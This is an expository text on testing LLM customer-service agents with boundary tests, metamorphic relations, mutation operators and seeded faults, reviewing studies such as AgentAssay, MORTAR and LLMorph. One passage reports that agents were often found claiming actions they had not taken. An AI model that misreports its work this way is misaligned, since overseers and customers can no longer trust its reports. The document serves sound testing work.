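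*AgentAssay* (2026) defines another measure, boundary coverage, as the share of tool boundaries that at least one run has reached. Tool boundaries are the minimum and maximum values of each tool parameter. If the refund tool accepts amounts from $0.01 to $10,000, those two values count and $500 doesn't, so an agent's tests could reach full coverage without ever testing the refund limit. The measure also counts any run that calls the tool with a boundary value, even if the call was incorrect.

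### Faults that threshold tests miss

A tester can only test limits she knows about. If a document in the shop's knowledge base sets a $100 limit for gift cards and she hasn't read it, tests around $500 won't reveal it. Software that writes tests can have similar gaps. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four language models had written for Java functions. The tests that ran covered over 93% of the relevant true-or-false values on average, but only 38.8% of empty inputs, 34.8% of missing ones and 23.8% of negative ones. These were conventional programs, but a refund agent can also encounter the kinds of input these tests often missed, such as a $0.00 order, a record with no total or a request for −$50.

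Limits can also interact. An agent may correctly handle a $500.00 return on day 10 and a $50 return on day 30, yet fail on a $500.00 return on day 30. Akbarova and colleagues cite strong dependencies between inputs as one reason boundary testing is difficult.

A vague term such as "severe" has no value one step below it to test. One of the intake programs' criteria depended on how severely a home needed repair, and an attorney who reviewed conversations with GPT-4-turbo found that the model failed to recognise how serious flimsy doors or locks can be. A tester can use clear cases on each side, such as a collapsed ceiling and a scuffed wall, but these don't test the cases in between, where people may also disagree about the answer.

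Finally, some faults lie far from any limit, as with the agent that refers $600 but pays $1,000. Catching them requires testing values across the whole range, including amounts in unusual formats.

### Another meaning of "boundary"

Some researchers use "boundary" for the point at which a model succeeds about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for prompts of this kind because prompts that a model almost always passes or fails say little about how capable it is. They give each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β, and model the probability of success as

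1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

which equals one half when θ = β. Their search favours prompts whose measured pass rate is close to 50%.

This boundary depends on the model and moves when the model improves. The $500 boundary is set by the policy and moves only when the shop changes its rule. A request for exactly $500.00 that the agent always pays correctly is on the policy's boundary but far from the model's. If the agent refers a rambling request for $900 to a manager only half the time, that request is on the model's boundary, even though the amount is far from $500.

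## Metamorphic relations that expect a change

A boundary test around $500 works because the policy includes a specific figure, which many rules don't. For example, a shop may tell its agent to send serious complaints to a manager without defining "serious". The tester still knows that a complaint about a flickering lamp doesn't become less serious when the customer adds that the lamp gave her an electric shock. Metamorphic relations of this kind specify how the outcome should change when the request does. They can catch an agent that always overlooks a relevant fact, which rewording the request cannot reveal.

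### Deriving a relation from a rule

The tester starts with the same list of facts as for a paraphrase, changes one, keeps the others, and works out from the policy how the change may affect the outcome.

She then looks for cases where the prediction fails. For example, "Adding an injury never removes the need for a manager" is false if the policy sends injuries straight to a safety team. She adds each exception to the relation's input condition. Where the policy gives no rule, she can base relations on general knowledge of the business, such as that cancelling an order returns its items to stock.

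Testers have mostly collected relations by studying examples. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving them from eight recurring mathematical structures, including order, symmetry and time reversal. An algorithm turns a description of a program's structure into patterns for relations, but experts still have to write the description. Li and colleagues applied the method to reactor physics, machine-learning models with built-in symmetries and database software, and list web applications as outside its scope. For a refund agent, the structures are more useful as questions the tester can ask, such as whether the amounts can be ordered, two items swapped or the action reversed.

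### Six forms of relation

| Form | Change to the request | Required outcome | Condition | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required difference | "Refund order 1182" becomes "Exchange order 1182" | The end states differ | The policy allows both for this order | The agent gives store credit instead of a refund |
| Monotonic change | The customer adds that the lamp gave her a shock | If the first complaint goes to a manager, so does the second | Injuries have no separate procedure | The agent never involves a manager |
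| Reversal | Exchanging a black lamp for a white one becomes exchanging a white one for a black one | The price adjustment keeps its size and changes sign | No exchange fee, and the same prices both times | The agent doubles every adjustment |
| Splitting and combining | Requests to refund two different orders go into one message | The total refunded stays the same | The limit applies to each order separately | The agent pays every refund 10% short |
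| Irrelevant fact | The customer adds that she has shopped there since 2019 | The end state stays the same | No rule favours long-standing customers | The agent ignores relevant facts too |
| Undoing | The customer changes her delivery address, then changes it back | The address matches the original | The order doesn't ship in between | The agent never changes the address |

In the reversal test, let *d*(*a*, *b*) be what the customer pays to exchange lamp *a* for lamp *b*, with a negative value for money she gets back. The relation is

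*d*(*a*, *b*) = −*d*(*b*, *a*)

If the white lamp costs $8 more, a customer pays $8 to exchange the other lamp for it and receives $8 for the reverse exchange. A $5 fee per exchange changes the amounts she pays to $13 and −$3, so a correct agent violates a relation that expects them to be opposites. The tester can fix the relation by requiring the two amounts to add up to $10, twice the fee.

For the combined request, suppose the orders cost $200 and $350. The agent should refund both, whether the customer asks in one message or two, because neither order exceeds the $500 limit. An agent that applies the limit to the whole message would send the combined request to a manager, and the relation catches this error. An agent that underpays by 10% refunds $495 either way and passes.

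Undoing applies only to reversible actions. Once an airline cancels a booking, for example, another passenger may take the seat. Even when the action is reversible, the tester should leave the activity log out of the comparison, because it correctly contains two entries.

An agent that replies politely but never changes a record would pass five of these six tests, because it refers neither complaint, adjusts no prices, refunds nothing in one message or two, and leaves the address as it was. It would fail only the test with a required difference, because its records end up the same after the refund request and the exchange request. Such an agent is plausible, since Advani often found agents reporting actions they had not taken. A set of relations should therefore include at least one required difference, and a test that changes an address and then changes it back should also check the address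 between the two changes.

Tests that require a change in behavior also complement tests that add an irrelevant fact. An agent that handles every request alike passes the irrelevant-fact test but fails the one that requires a change. An agent that changes course whenever the customer adds a sentence fails the irrelevant-fact test and passes the other.

### The catalogue of 191 relations

Most published relations for language software expect no change. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, selected 44 that defined relations for systems that process natural language, and extracted 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks. The most common output relation is equivalence, for instance after introducing a misspelling, substituting a synonym or changing active voice to passive. The second most common is difference, for instance after adding a negation. Only a few relations predict the direction of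 a change, and most of those concern sentiment analysis, where a program rates how positive or negative a text is.

One directional relation adds emphasising adverbs. If "The staff were helpful" becomes "The staff were extremely helpful", the sentiment should become stronger. The program has to return a score, because the label "positive" for both sentences would hide any change. The tester should leave out negated sentences, because "The food was not extremely good" is, if anything, milder than "The food was not good".

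Another relation adds positive sentences one at a time and expects the text to become gradually more positive. With the original *x*₁ and two longer versions, and allowing for scores that have already reached the maximum, the requirement is

*s*(*x*₁) ≤ *s*(*x*₂) ≤ *s*(*x*₃)

where *s* is the sentiment score. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 violate it. A tester who compared only the first and last versions would miss the drop.

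Equivalence is popular partly because it is simple, as Cho and colleagues suggest, and because it works for outputs that have no natural order, such as a refund and an exchange. But an agent's behaviour also includes many quantities that can be ordered, such as the amount it pays, the number of approvals it requests and the number of tool calls it makes. The catalogue covers only systems that turn text into text, so testers of agents have to write relations for these quantities themselves.

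### AgentAssay: relations and mutations for agent workflows

*AgentAssay* proposes relations for agents that work in several steps, and groups them into four families.

| Family | Relations |
|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering the retrieved documents leaves the facts in the answer the same. Reordering the list of tools leaves the result the same. |
| Perturbation | A harder task doesn't get a higher average score than an easier one. A little noise in the input leaves the verdict the same. |
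| Composition | If the first agent in a chain produces a correct result, the second usually does too. Replacing an agent with an equivalent one leaves the verdict the same. |
| Oracle | The output has the required format. It respects limits stated in the request, such as a maximum length. For some tasks, applying the agent to its own output changes nothing further. |

Only the relation between difficulty and score predicts a direction. It needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the agent's own scores, since otherwise the relation would hold automatically. The format and length requirements concern a single output, so under the definition used here they are ordinary checks, not metamorphic relations. The last relation in the table suggests a useful refund test, in which a customer sends the same refund request twice and the agent should pay only once.

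An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so *AgentAssay* compares versions by their violation rates. Suppose the old version of an agent violates a relation in 2% of pairs and the new version in 12%. With enough runs, the increase is evidence that the update made the agent worse, even though neither version satisfies the relation every time.

The framework also defines 12 mutation operators, which alter one part of an agent so that testers can see whether their tests notice:

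- Four change the prompt by substituting a synonym, reordering instructions, inserting irrelevant text or dropping an instruction.
- Three change the tools by removing one, reordering the list or adding misleading information to a description.
- Two change the model, to a comparable one or to an older or weaker one.
- Three change the context by cutting it short, inserting irrelevant passages or reordering its parts.

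A test suite detects a mutation if the suite's verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly, or the distribution of outputs or recorded steps shifts. The mutation score is the share of behaviour-changing mutations that the suite detects.

An altered agent can count as detected just because its recorded steps shift, even if it looks up an order twice and then pays the correct refund. A high mutation score would therefore not show that the tests catch wrong refunds. Some of the operators also don't create faults. *AgentAssay* notes that a good agent should withstand a synonym in its prompt but react to a missing instruction.

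The experiments covered online shopping, customer support and code generation, with five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 7,605 runs cost $227. In the first phase, each of seven parts of the framework processed 50 runs for every combination of model and scenario, so the metamorphic and mutation parts received 750 runs each. The main results of this phase are token counts, costs and response times, with no violation rates for the relations and no mutation scores. Four of the five models averaged between 106 and 142 tokens per run, which suggests that the tasks were very short.

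The second phase compared ways of detecting a change in an agent's behaviour. One of them, behavioural fingerprinting, summarises each run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and what the run cost, and compares groups of runs statistically. *AgentAssay* reports a detection power of 86% for fingerprinting, though 79% in another passage, and 0% for comparing pass rates. All the agents passed all their tasks, so there was no drop in the pass rate to find. The experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation. The 86% therefore measures how well fingerprinting detects some difference in behaviour, and the share of real faults it would find is unknown.

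*AgentAssay* also claims that testers can check relations on recorded runs at no extra cost. This works only if the records contain both runs in a pair. A shop's logs may hold thousands of refund requests but no two that differ only in the order's total, in which case testers would have to run the missing versions.

### Relations for conversations

The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies, 70 of which apply metamorphic testing to language models or systems built on them. Several do more than reword a single message. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) changes the history of a conversation without rewording the questions.

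Their test conversations consist of questions with one factual answer each, in which later questions often depend on earlier ones. MORTAR changes the sequence, for example by shuffling, removing or repeating questions. The same change can be harmless for one question and fatal for another, so an automatic check decides whether each question still has the context it needs. Let *Q* be the questions that came before it in the original conversation and *Q*′ those that come before it in the altered one. If the two provide equivalent context, the answers *o* and *o*′ must be close:

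*Q*′ ≡ *Q* ⇒ Δ(*o*′, *o*) ≤ ε

where Δ measures the difference between two texts and ε is the tolerance. If essential information is missing, the system should no longer give the original answer.

Suppose a customer writes "I have a question about order 1182", then "Has it arrived?", then "Please refund it." If the second message is removed, "it" still clearly means order 1182, so the outcome should stay the same. If the first two are removed, "it" is unclear, and an agent that still refunds order 1182 has guessed, unless the customer's account shows only that order.

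Guo and colleagues used MORTAR to test eight dialogue systems based on language models. It found 51% more violations per test case than the best method that alters single messages, with 24.6% higher precision, and over 42% of its findings were unique. But these systems only answered questions. Earlier messages to an agent can also change its records, so equivalent context has to include equivalent records. If a customer asks for $300 back on an order and later asks for another $300, removing the first request changes the correct response to the second from a referral to a refund, even though the second message is clear without the first.

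### Agents that succeed inefficiently

An agent can reach the correct end state and still waste time and money. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, looked for this in simulated household robots. In one example, a robot needed 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added an intermediate goal.

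The relation behind this test is that a detour cannot shorten the best route. With *C* for the number of steps, *A* for the start, *B* for the intermediate goal and *D* for the destination,

*C*(*A* → *B*) + *C*(*B* → *D*) ≥ *C*(*A* → *D*)

This test doesn't require knowing the shortest route. The 113-step run also ends at the toilet, so the 367-step route was not the shortest. Wu and colleagues used three more relations with the same logic. Replacing one of the robot's planned actions with an unrelated one, making the goal stricter, or changing only the room's appearance should never lead to a shorter solution.

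Four planning models, which steered robots in a simulator rather than serving customers, violated the relations in 31.9% of tests on average. A violation shows that a shorter route existed, but not necessarily that the robot planned badly. A robot that can't see the whole house has to search, and the run with the detour may have found the shorter route by luck.

The idea also applies to tool calls. If an agent makes 12 calls to refund an order but only five to refund it and confirm the customer's address, at least seven of the 12 were unnecessary. An agent that makes seven unnecessary calls on each request still passes, because the combined request doesn't take fewer calls than the refund alone.

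### Tax brackets and rates of change

Some rules specify how fast an outcome should grow. Under progressive taxation, for example, the tax rate rises with income. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) points out that a faulty program with one flat rate can still satisfy the relation that higher income leads to higher tax. It therefore introduces higher-order relations, which compare rates of change across several taxpayers.

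Suppose the correct tax is 10% of income up to $30,000 and 30% of anything above it:

| Income | Correct tax | Flat tax of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $40,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Both columns rise with income. But the correct tax rises by $4,000 and then by $6,000, while the flat tax rises by $4,000 each time. With *T* for the tax, the relation

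*T*(60,000) − *T*(40,000) > *T*(40,000) − *T*(20,000)

catches the flat rate. It holds only if the incomes lie in different brackets. At $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 the correct tax rises by $6,000 each time, and a strict inequality would raise a false alarm. The relation also misses a misplaced bracket. If the program switches rates at $35,000, the increases are $3,000 and $6,000, so it passes.

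The software under test here is a conventional tax program. A group of language-model agents writes its code from legal documents, and language models also supply the relations. The study therefore does not measure how well a model calculates tax when a customer asks it to, but the same relation could test an agent that quotes fees with rising rates.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Metamorphic relations are well suited to testing probability forecasts, because nobody knows the correct answer when the forecast is made. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied consistency checks to language models' forecasts in 2023. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) added a way to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is.

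One of its checks uses three forecasts. Let *P* be "the parcel arrives late" and *Q* "the customer asks for a refund". Probability theory requires

F(*P*) × F(*Q* given *P*) = F(*P* and *Q*)

where F is the model's forecast. If the model answers 50%, 60% and 40%, it is inconsistent, because 50% of 60% is 30%.

The paper measures the inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, with a scoring rule deciding the payoffs. Suppose each forecast scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the forecast for *Q* given *P* doesn't count if the parcel arrives on time. Under the paper's formulas, the trader should answer about 53.5%, 65.2% and 34.8%, which are consistent. Her total score is then about 0.011 higher than the model's whether the parcel is on time, late with a refund request, or late without one.

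A model can pass this check with inaccurate forecasts. Forecasts of 90%, 90% and 81% are consistent with each other even if only one parcel in a hundred arrives late.

### Relations that are wrong

A metamorphic relation can seem obvious but be false. Suppose the shop sells mugs at $10 each and takes 20% off orders of 60 or more, so 59 mugs cost $590 but 60 cost $480. A tester who assumes that a larger order always costs more would wrongly expect that adding mugs never turns a referral to a manager into a direct refund.

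| Mugs | Total | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | $510 | Manager |
| 60 | $480 | Refund |

A correct agent violates the relation. The tester can fix it by comparing totals instead of quantities, or replace it with a requirement that the price per mug must not rise with the quantity. The discount also breaks the relation that a combined order costs the same as its parts ordered separately, because two orders of 30 mugs cost $600 together and one order of 60 costs $480. Li and colleagues give an example from nuclear engineering, where the combined effect of several banks of control rods is not the sum of their separate effects.

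When a test fails, the tester should first check both outcomes against the policy. If both are correct, either the relation is wrong or the input didn't meet the relation's condition.

### Checking relations proposed by language models

Language models can propose relations quickly, but some of them are plausible but wrong, like the one about mugs. Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustified or false. A larger study by Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 37 systems. The models proposed valid relations that human testers had overlooked, but also many convincing wrong ones. All these models are now old, so newer ones may have different error rates.

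The survey describes several ways to filter the proposals. In SVPrompt-MR, the model checks its own relations against domain knowledge and revises them after expert comments. For a program used in nuclear safety design, it produced all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. In another approach, the model fills in a fixed set of patterns and experts review the results. MR-Coupler, which writes complete tests from source code, validates them with mutation analysis, which deliberately changes the program to see whether the tests can fail.

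The changes to the input also need checking. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools that detect defects in code, which found that many publicly shared transformations altered a program's behaviour when they were meant to preserve it.

For the refund rule, a tester can do much of the filtering with a short program that calculates totals and applies the limit correctly. She runs each proposed relation on thousands of random pairs of orders. The relation about the number of mugs fails as soon as a pair such as 51 and 60 comes up, so she rejects or corrects it. She then deletes the limit from the program and runs the remaining relations again. Any relation that still always passes is no use for finding a missing limit, though it may find other faults.

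This method works only if the tester can write the rule as code. "Send serious complaints to a manager" can't be written that way, so people have to judge the relation instead. The tester can show several colleagues pairs of complaints and ask which one in each pair is more serious, without saying which one was altered. The tester then leaves out any pairs the colleagues disagree on.

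## Comparison with correct answers and human judgement

A violation in a metamorphic test may come from a mistake in the system or in the test. To find out which, researchers can check recorded correct answers, if there are any, or read the violations one by one. Cho and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of 191 relations, did both in an experiment with about 560,000 tests.

### The LLMorph experiment

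Their program, LLMorph, implements 36 of the metamorphic relations. They ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text (relation extraction). The models didn't have to call tools, follow a policy or change records. The results are therefore better evidence about metamorphic testing than about today's agents.

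For each task, Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 source inputs at random from a dataset with known answers. They used ordinary code to make simple changes, such as adding spaces, and Hermes 2 to make more complex ones, such as paraphrases. Hermes 2, which therefore wrote many of the test inputs, was also one of the models under test.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example of a violation by GPT-4o in *LLMORPH*. The passage said that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. GPT-4o was told to use only the passage and answered "unknown", but after LLMorph added spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The first answer was right because the passage doesn't mention that glaciers carve cirques, although they do.

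On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation, with a range from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

| Change to the input | Required outcome | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 implies text 2, and text 2 implies text 3 | Text 1 doesn't contradict text 3 | 0% |
| Different capitalisation | Same answer | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 17% |
| Misspelled word | Same answer | 20% |
| Added negation | Different answer | 27% |
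| Removed keywords | Different answer | 39% |
| Two entities in a one-way relation swapped | Opposite relation | 80% |

The relation about contradiction is easy to satisfy because it allows two of the three possible answers. The relation about swapping two entities is harder to satisfy. If Ann is Ben's mother in a text, the model has to change its answer from "mother" to "child" when the two names are swapped.

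GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%, compared with 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. The rate varied more by task than by model, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for relation extraction.

### Comparison with labelled answers

Cho and colleagues used the datasets' labels to check whether each source answer was correct. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

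| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

Violations appeared for 10 of the 37 wrong source answers (about 27%) and 11 of the 64 right ones (about 17%). The other 73% of wrong answers passed. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the source input wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way, and an invariance relation cannot detect consistent errors.

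The labels cover only the source answer, so the 17% is not a false-alarm rate. When a model answers the source correctly and the follow-up wrongly, the test correctly reports a real fault. The 27% is not a detection rate for all faults either, because it leaves out mistakes that occur only in the follow-up answer and includes false alarms that happen to coincide with a wrong source answer.

Cho and colleagues treat the 11% as faults that labelled data misses. But for invariance relations such as paraphrase, the source input's label also applies to the follow-up input, so checking both answers against that label would find these faults too.

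The gap between 27% and 17% also shrinks when the tasks are considered separately. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Task | Wrong source answers | Violations when the source is wrong | Violations when the source is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 29% | 21% | 18% |
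| Sentiment | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 34% | 31% |

Within each task, violations were almost as common when the source answer was right as when it was wrong. Much of the overall gap comes from relation extraction, which had both the most wrong answers and the most violations. Some of the answers marked wrong in that task were probably right, because the dataset lists several correct relations for each text and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label.

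In this experiment, a violation was a reason to inspect both answers, but it provided hardly any evidence that the original answer was the wrong one.

### Human review of the violations

Cho and colleagues also read a random sample of the violations, three for each combination of model, task and relation. They divided the sample among the three of them. A web page showed each reviewer the inputs, outputs and relation, and highlighted the differences. They judged 62% of the sample to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms.

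The paper gives the sample size as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results. *LLMORPH* and a later article by Terragni use 937. Both figures are possible, since taking up to three violations for each of 108 task-relation pairs on each of three models gives at most 972.

The 62% figure counts every combination equally, so the share of real faults among all violations may differ. Suppose one relation produces 900 violations, of which 450 are real faults, and another produces 100, of which 90 are real. Reading equal numbers from each gives an average of 70%, but only 54% of all 1,000 violations are real faults.

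The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The extremes may rest on very few cases, because a relation used for only one task had at most nine violations in the sample, three per model. Cho and colleagues recommend one such relation, which swaps two entities, for finding many faults with few false alarms, but they also suspect that their software counted some valid answers to it as violations. A tester should read more than nine cases before relying on this relation.

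### Causes of false alarms

The most common cause was an input change that altered too much or too little. In one example, a program that adds misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The relation still required the same answer, although a reader might no longer recognise the question. Synonyms can also alter too much, depending on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the sentiment score.

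A test raises a false alarm when its relation requires a different answer but the change to the input is too small to alter the correct one. For example, an instruction to remove keywords doesn't define which words are key. If a program removes "please" from a refund request, a correct agent still pays the same refund, but the test counts this as a failure.

Machine-made test inputs often failed to keep the original meaning even before LLMs wrote them. For *AEON* (2022), people rated 500 such inputs on how well they kept the meaning. The average score was 2.6, and anything below 3 counted as inconsistent. The paper's tool, also called AEON, scores test inputs automatically, and discarding those with low scores reduced false alarms.

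Comparing free text also caused false alarms. LLMorph converts two answers into embeddings and measures their similarity. By default, it treats answers as equivalent at a similarity of 0.8 or higher and as different below 0.4. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying the same thing, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another caused no such problems, because the model chooses among three fixed labels that a program can compare exactly.

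An LLM judge could compare the answers instead. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses one because rule-based scoring often fails when an answer departs from the expected format. But that judge is given the correct answer, which a metamorphic test usually lacks. Judges also add noise, because the same judge can return different verdicts on an identical prompt (*JudgeSense*, 2026).

Some questions have several right answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I can correctly answer "son" or "successor". If it gives one answer for the source input and the other for the follow-up, LLMorph reports a violation. Such cases made up 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

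Only one violation in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for its input. False relations may be more common when a language model writes the test. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for software that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test assumed that adding spaces at the end of a file never changes its content, which is false for some blocks of text that lack a final line break. The researchers asked ChatGPT to correct the test, but the correction mostly covered files that ended like their examples.

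For a refund agent, comparing end states avoids most of the trouble with comparing free text, because a program can compare two refund amounts exactly. Bad rewordings are still a problem, and so are requests with several acceptable end states, such as booking the cheapest flight when two flights tie for the lowest price.

### Re-running the violations

Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had ended in a violation and ran each one nine more times with identical inputs. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. Chance disagreement cannot explain the tests that always failed, because a test that fails by chance in 18% of runs has a probability of only 0.18⁹, or about one in five million, of failing nine more times in a row. The researchers did not re-run the tests that had passed, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those would fail on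 another attempt.

A violation that appears in every run can still be a false alarm. For the violations that people had reviewed, the results were:

| Reviewers' verdict | Failed all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real fault | 21% |
| False alarm from a bad change to the input | 46% |
| False alarm from the comparison of outputs | 0% to 11%, depending on the type |

A paraphrase that changes the meaning of a request produces a repeatable false alarm, because every run uses the same altered input. Suppose a paraphrase of a refund request changes order 1182 to order 1128, and the customer has placed both orders. A perfect agent refunds order 1182 after the original message and order 1128 after the paraphrase, so the test fails every time.

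A real fault may appear only in some runs. If an agent always handles the original correctly but mishandles a sound paraphrase 80% of the time, the chance that all ten runs of the test fail is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. False alarms from comparing free text are also intermittent, because the model words its answer differently each time and another wording may pass.

Keeping only the violations that appeared in all ten runs would therefore more than double the ratio of bad rewordings to real faults. Re-running helps remove chance disagreement, but someone still has to check the rewordings, preferably before the first run.

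Repeatable false alarms matter less when a tester compares two versions of an agent, because the same bad rewording tends to cause a violation in both. Terragni recommends running a set of metamorphic relations after every change to the model or the prompt and checking whether the violation rate rises or falls.

### Testing generated code by running it

Programs are easier to compare than free text, because a tester can run two of them on the same inputs and check whether the results match. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, used this to look for mistakes in code written by GPT-4. Their method has four steps:

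1. GPT-4 writes a program from a task description. This is the program under test.
2. GPT-4 paraphrases the description five times and writes a program from each paraphrase. The examples and the format of the inputs and outputs stay the same.
3. A tool generates 20 inputs, and all six programs run on them.
4. The method reports the original program as wrong if at least three of the five others give a different result on at least one input.

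Wang and Zhu tried this on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with known solutions. GPT-4 solved 140 of the tasks correctly.

| | Reported as wrong | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 24 wrong programs | 18 | 6 |
| 140 correct programs | 12 | 128 |

The method detected 75% of the wrong programs and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the correct ones. Because there were only 24 wrong programs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

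The 8.6% can't be compared directly with the 38% in the LLMorph review because the two figures have different denominators. Wang and Zhu divide the false alarms by the number of correct programs (12 of 140), while Cho and colleagues divide them by the number of violations reviewed. Using Cho and colleagues' method, Wang and Zhu's figure is 40% (12 of 30), so a developer who investigated an alarm would have found a real mistake about as often in either study.

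The 75% and 27% detection rates aren't directly comparable either. An LLMorph test usually compares two answers, whereas Wang and Zhu compared each program with five others on 20 inputs, which gave them many more chances to detect a mistake. The 27% also counts only cases where the source answer was wrong.

Much of the detection came from repetition. When Wang and Zhu gave GPT-4 the same description five times without rewording it, they still found 58.3% of the wrong programs, or 14 of 24, though the accuracy and precision they report for this variant fit 13. Paraphrasing caught only four or five more. Wang and Zhu also tried reporting an error whenever any of the other programs disagreed, which raised false alarms to 22.1% of the correct programs. They give the detection rate for this rule as 83.3%, or 20 programs, but their other figures fit 18, the same number as with paraphrasing.

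Running the programs avoids the need to compare free text, but bad paraphrases remain a problem. In one task, the program had to remove all elements occurring more than once from a list, so 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 3. The paraphrases used the wording "eliminate any repeating integers" or "any duplicate integers", which could also mean keeping one copy of each number and returning 1, 2, 3. Wang and Zhu attribute the false alarm to the similarity of the paraphrases, which led GPT-4 to make the same mistake each time, so the wrong programs outvoted the correct one. The shift in meaning probably contributed too.

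Similarity also explains most of the wrong programs that the method missed. In one case, the paraphrases were so close to the original description that GPT-4 repeated its error in every program.

### Shared errors and several correct results

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, left out paraphrasing altogether. They had 16 models write ten programs from each description and compared the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. If a program gives a wrong result with probability *e*, and every input has exactly one right result, then two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

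P(disagreement) ≤ *e* + *e* = 2*e*

and any disagreement proves that the model makes errors on that task. The method detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, and it raised no false alarms. Its alarms are less specific than Wang and Zhu's, because they identify a task on which some program is wrong without saying which program.

Agreement between programs is weaker evidence that they are correct than disagreement is that one is wrong. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was still 19% on one benchmark and 5% on the other, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks.

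On harder problems, two attempts can be more likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that GPT-4o solved in 7% of attempts, while its most common wrong solution appeared in 23%. Two independent attempts would both produce that wrong solution 5.3% of the time (0.23²) and both be correct 0.5% of the time (0.07²), so agreement on the wrong solution is about eleven times as likely. Across 175 recent programming problems, translating the description into Chinese and comparing the resulting programs added little confidence that a program was correct.

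The same problem shows why the proof by Valentin and colleagues requires each input to have only one correct result. The program must replace each question mark in a text with a letter so that the text contains a given sequence of letters. For the text "??" and the sequence "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct, so two correct programs can disagree.

Dai and colleagues had more success with changes that force the model to solve the problem in a different way. They asked for a second program that works backwards from the results to the inputs, then checked whether the two programs were consistent. The two usually need different algorithms, so they are unlikely to contain matching mistakes. With GPT-4o, programs that passed such a check were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than programs that passed the best alternative check, which used conditions written by a language model.

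## Seeded faults in customer-service agents

Suppose one set of tests reports five failures in a refund agent and another reports two. The first set may be better at finding faults, or three of its reports may be false alarms. Even if every report is correct, the counts don't show how many faults the tests missed.

A tester can know how many faults there are to find by planting them herself. For example, she can make eight copies of the agent, change one rule in each and run the tests on every copy. These planted errors are called seeded faults.

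A seeded change may not create a fault. Rewording "up to and including $500" as "at most $500" changes the policy's text but not its meaning, so no test should detect it. Seeded faults may also differ from the mistakes developers make. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) cites work by Just and colleagues on conventional programs, where the share of seeded faults that tests detected was a useful guide to how well they detected real ones. *AgentAssay* extends the argument to agents, but only by assuming that complex faults are linked to simple ones that the tests can catch.

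### AgentEval: tests from a map of conversations

AgentEval and its successor AdaT² were evaluated with seeded faults. Both tools send messages to an agent and read its replies, but have no access to its prompt, tool calls or database.

In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, AgentEval starts with 12 exploratory conversations, or 16 for a banking agent. A language model labels each reply by what the agent is doing, such as "request confirmation", and uses the same label for replies that do the same thing in different words. The labels become points in a graph, with a link between two labels if one reply directly followed the other. For each point, a language model then writes tests that disturb the conversation there. If the agent normally asks "Shall I go ahead and cancel?" before cancelling a booking, a test might have the customer answer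 "yes" before the agent has asked. An LLM judge reads the resulting conversation and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

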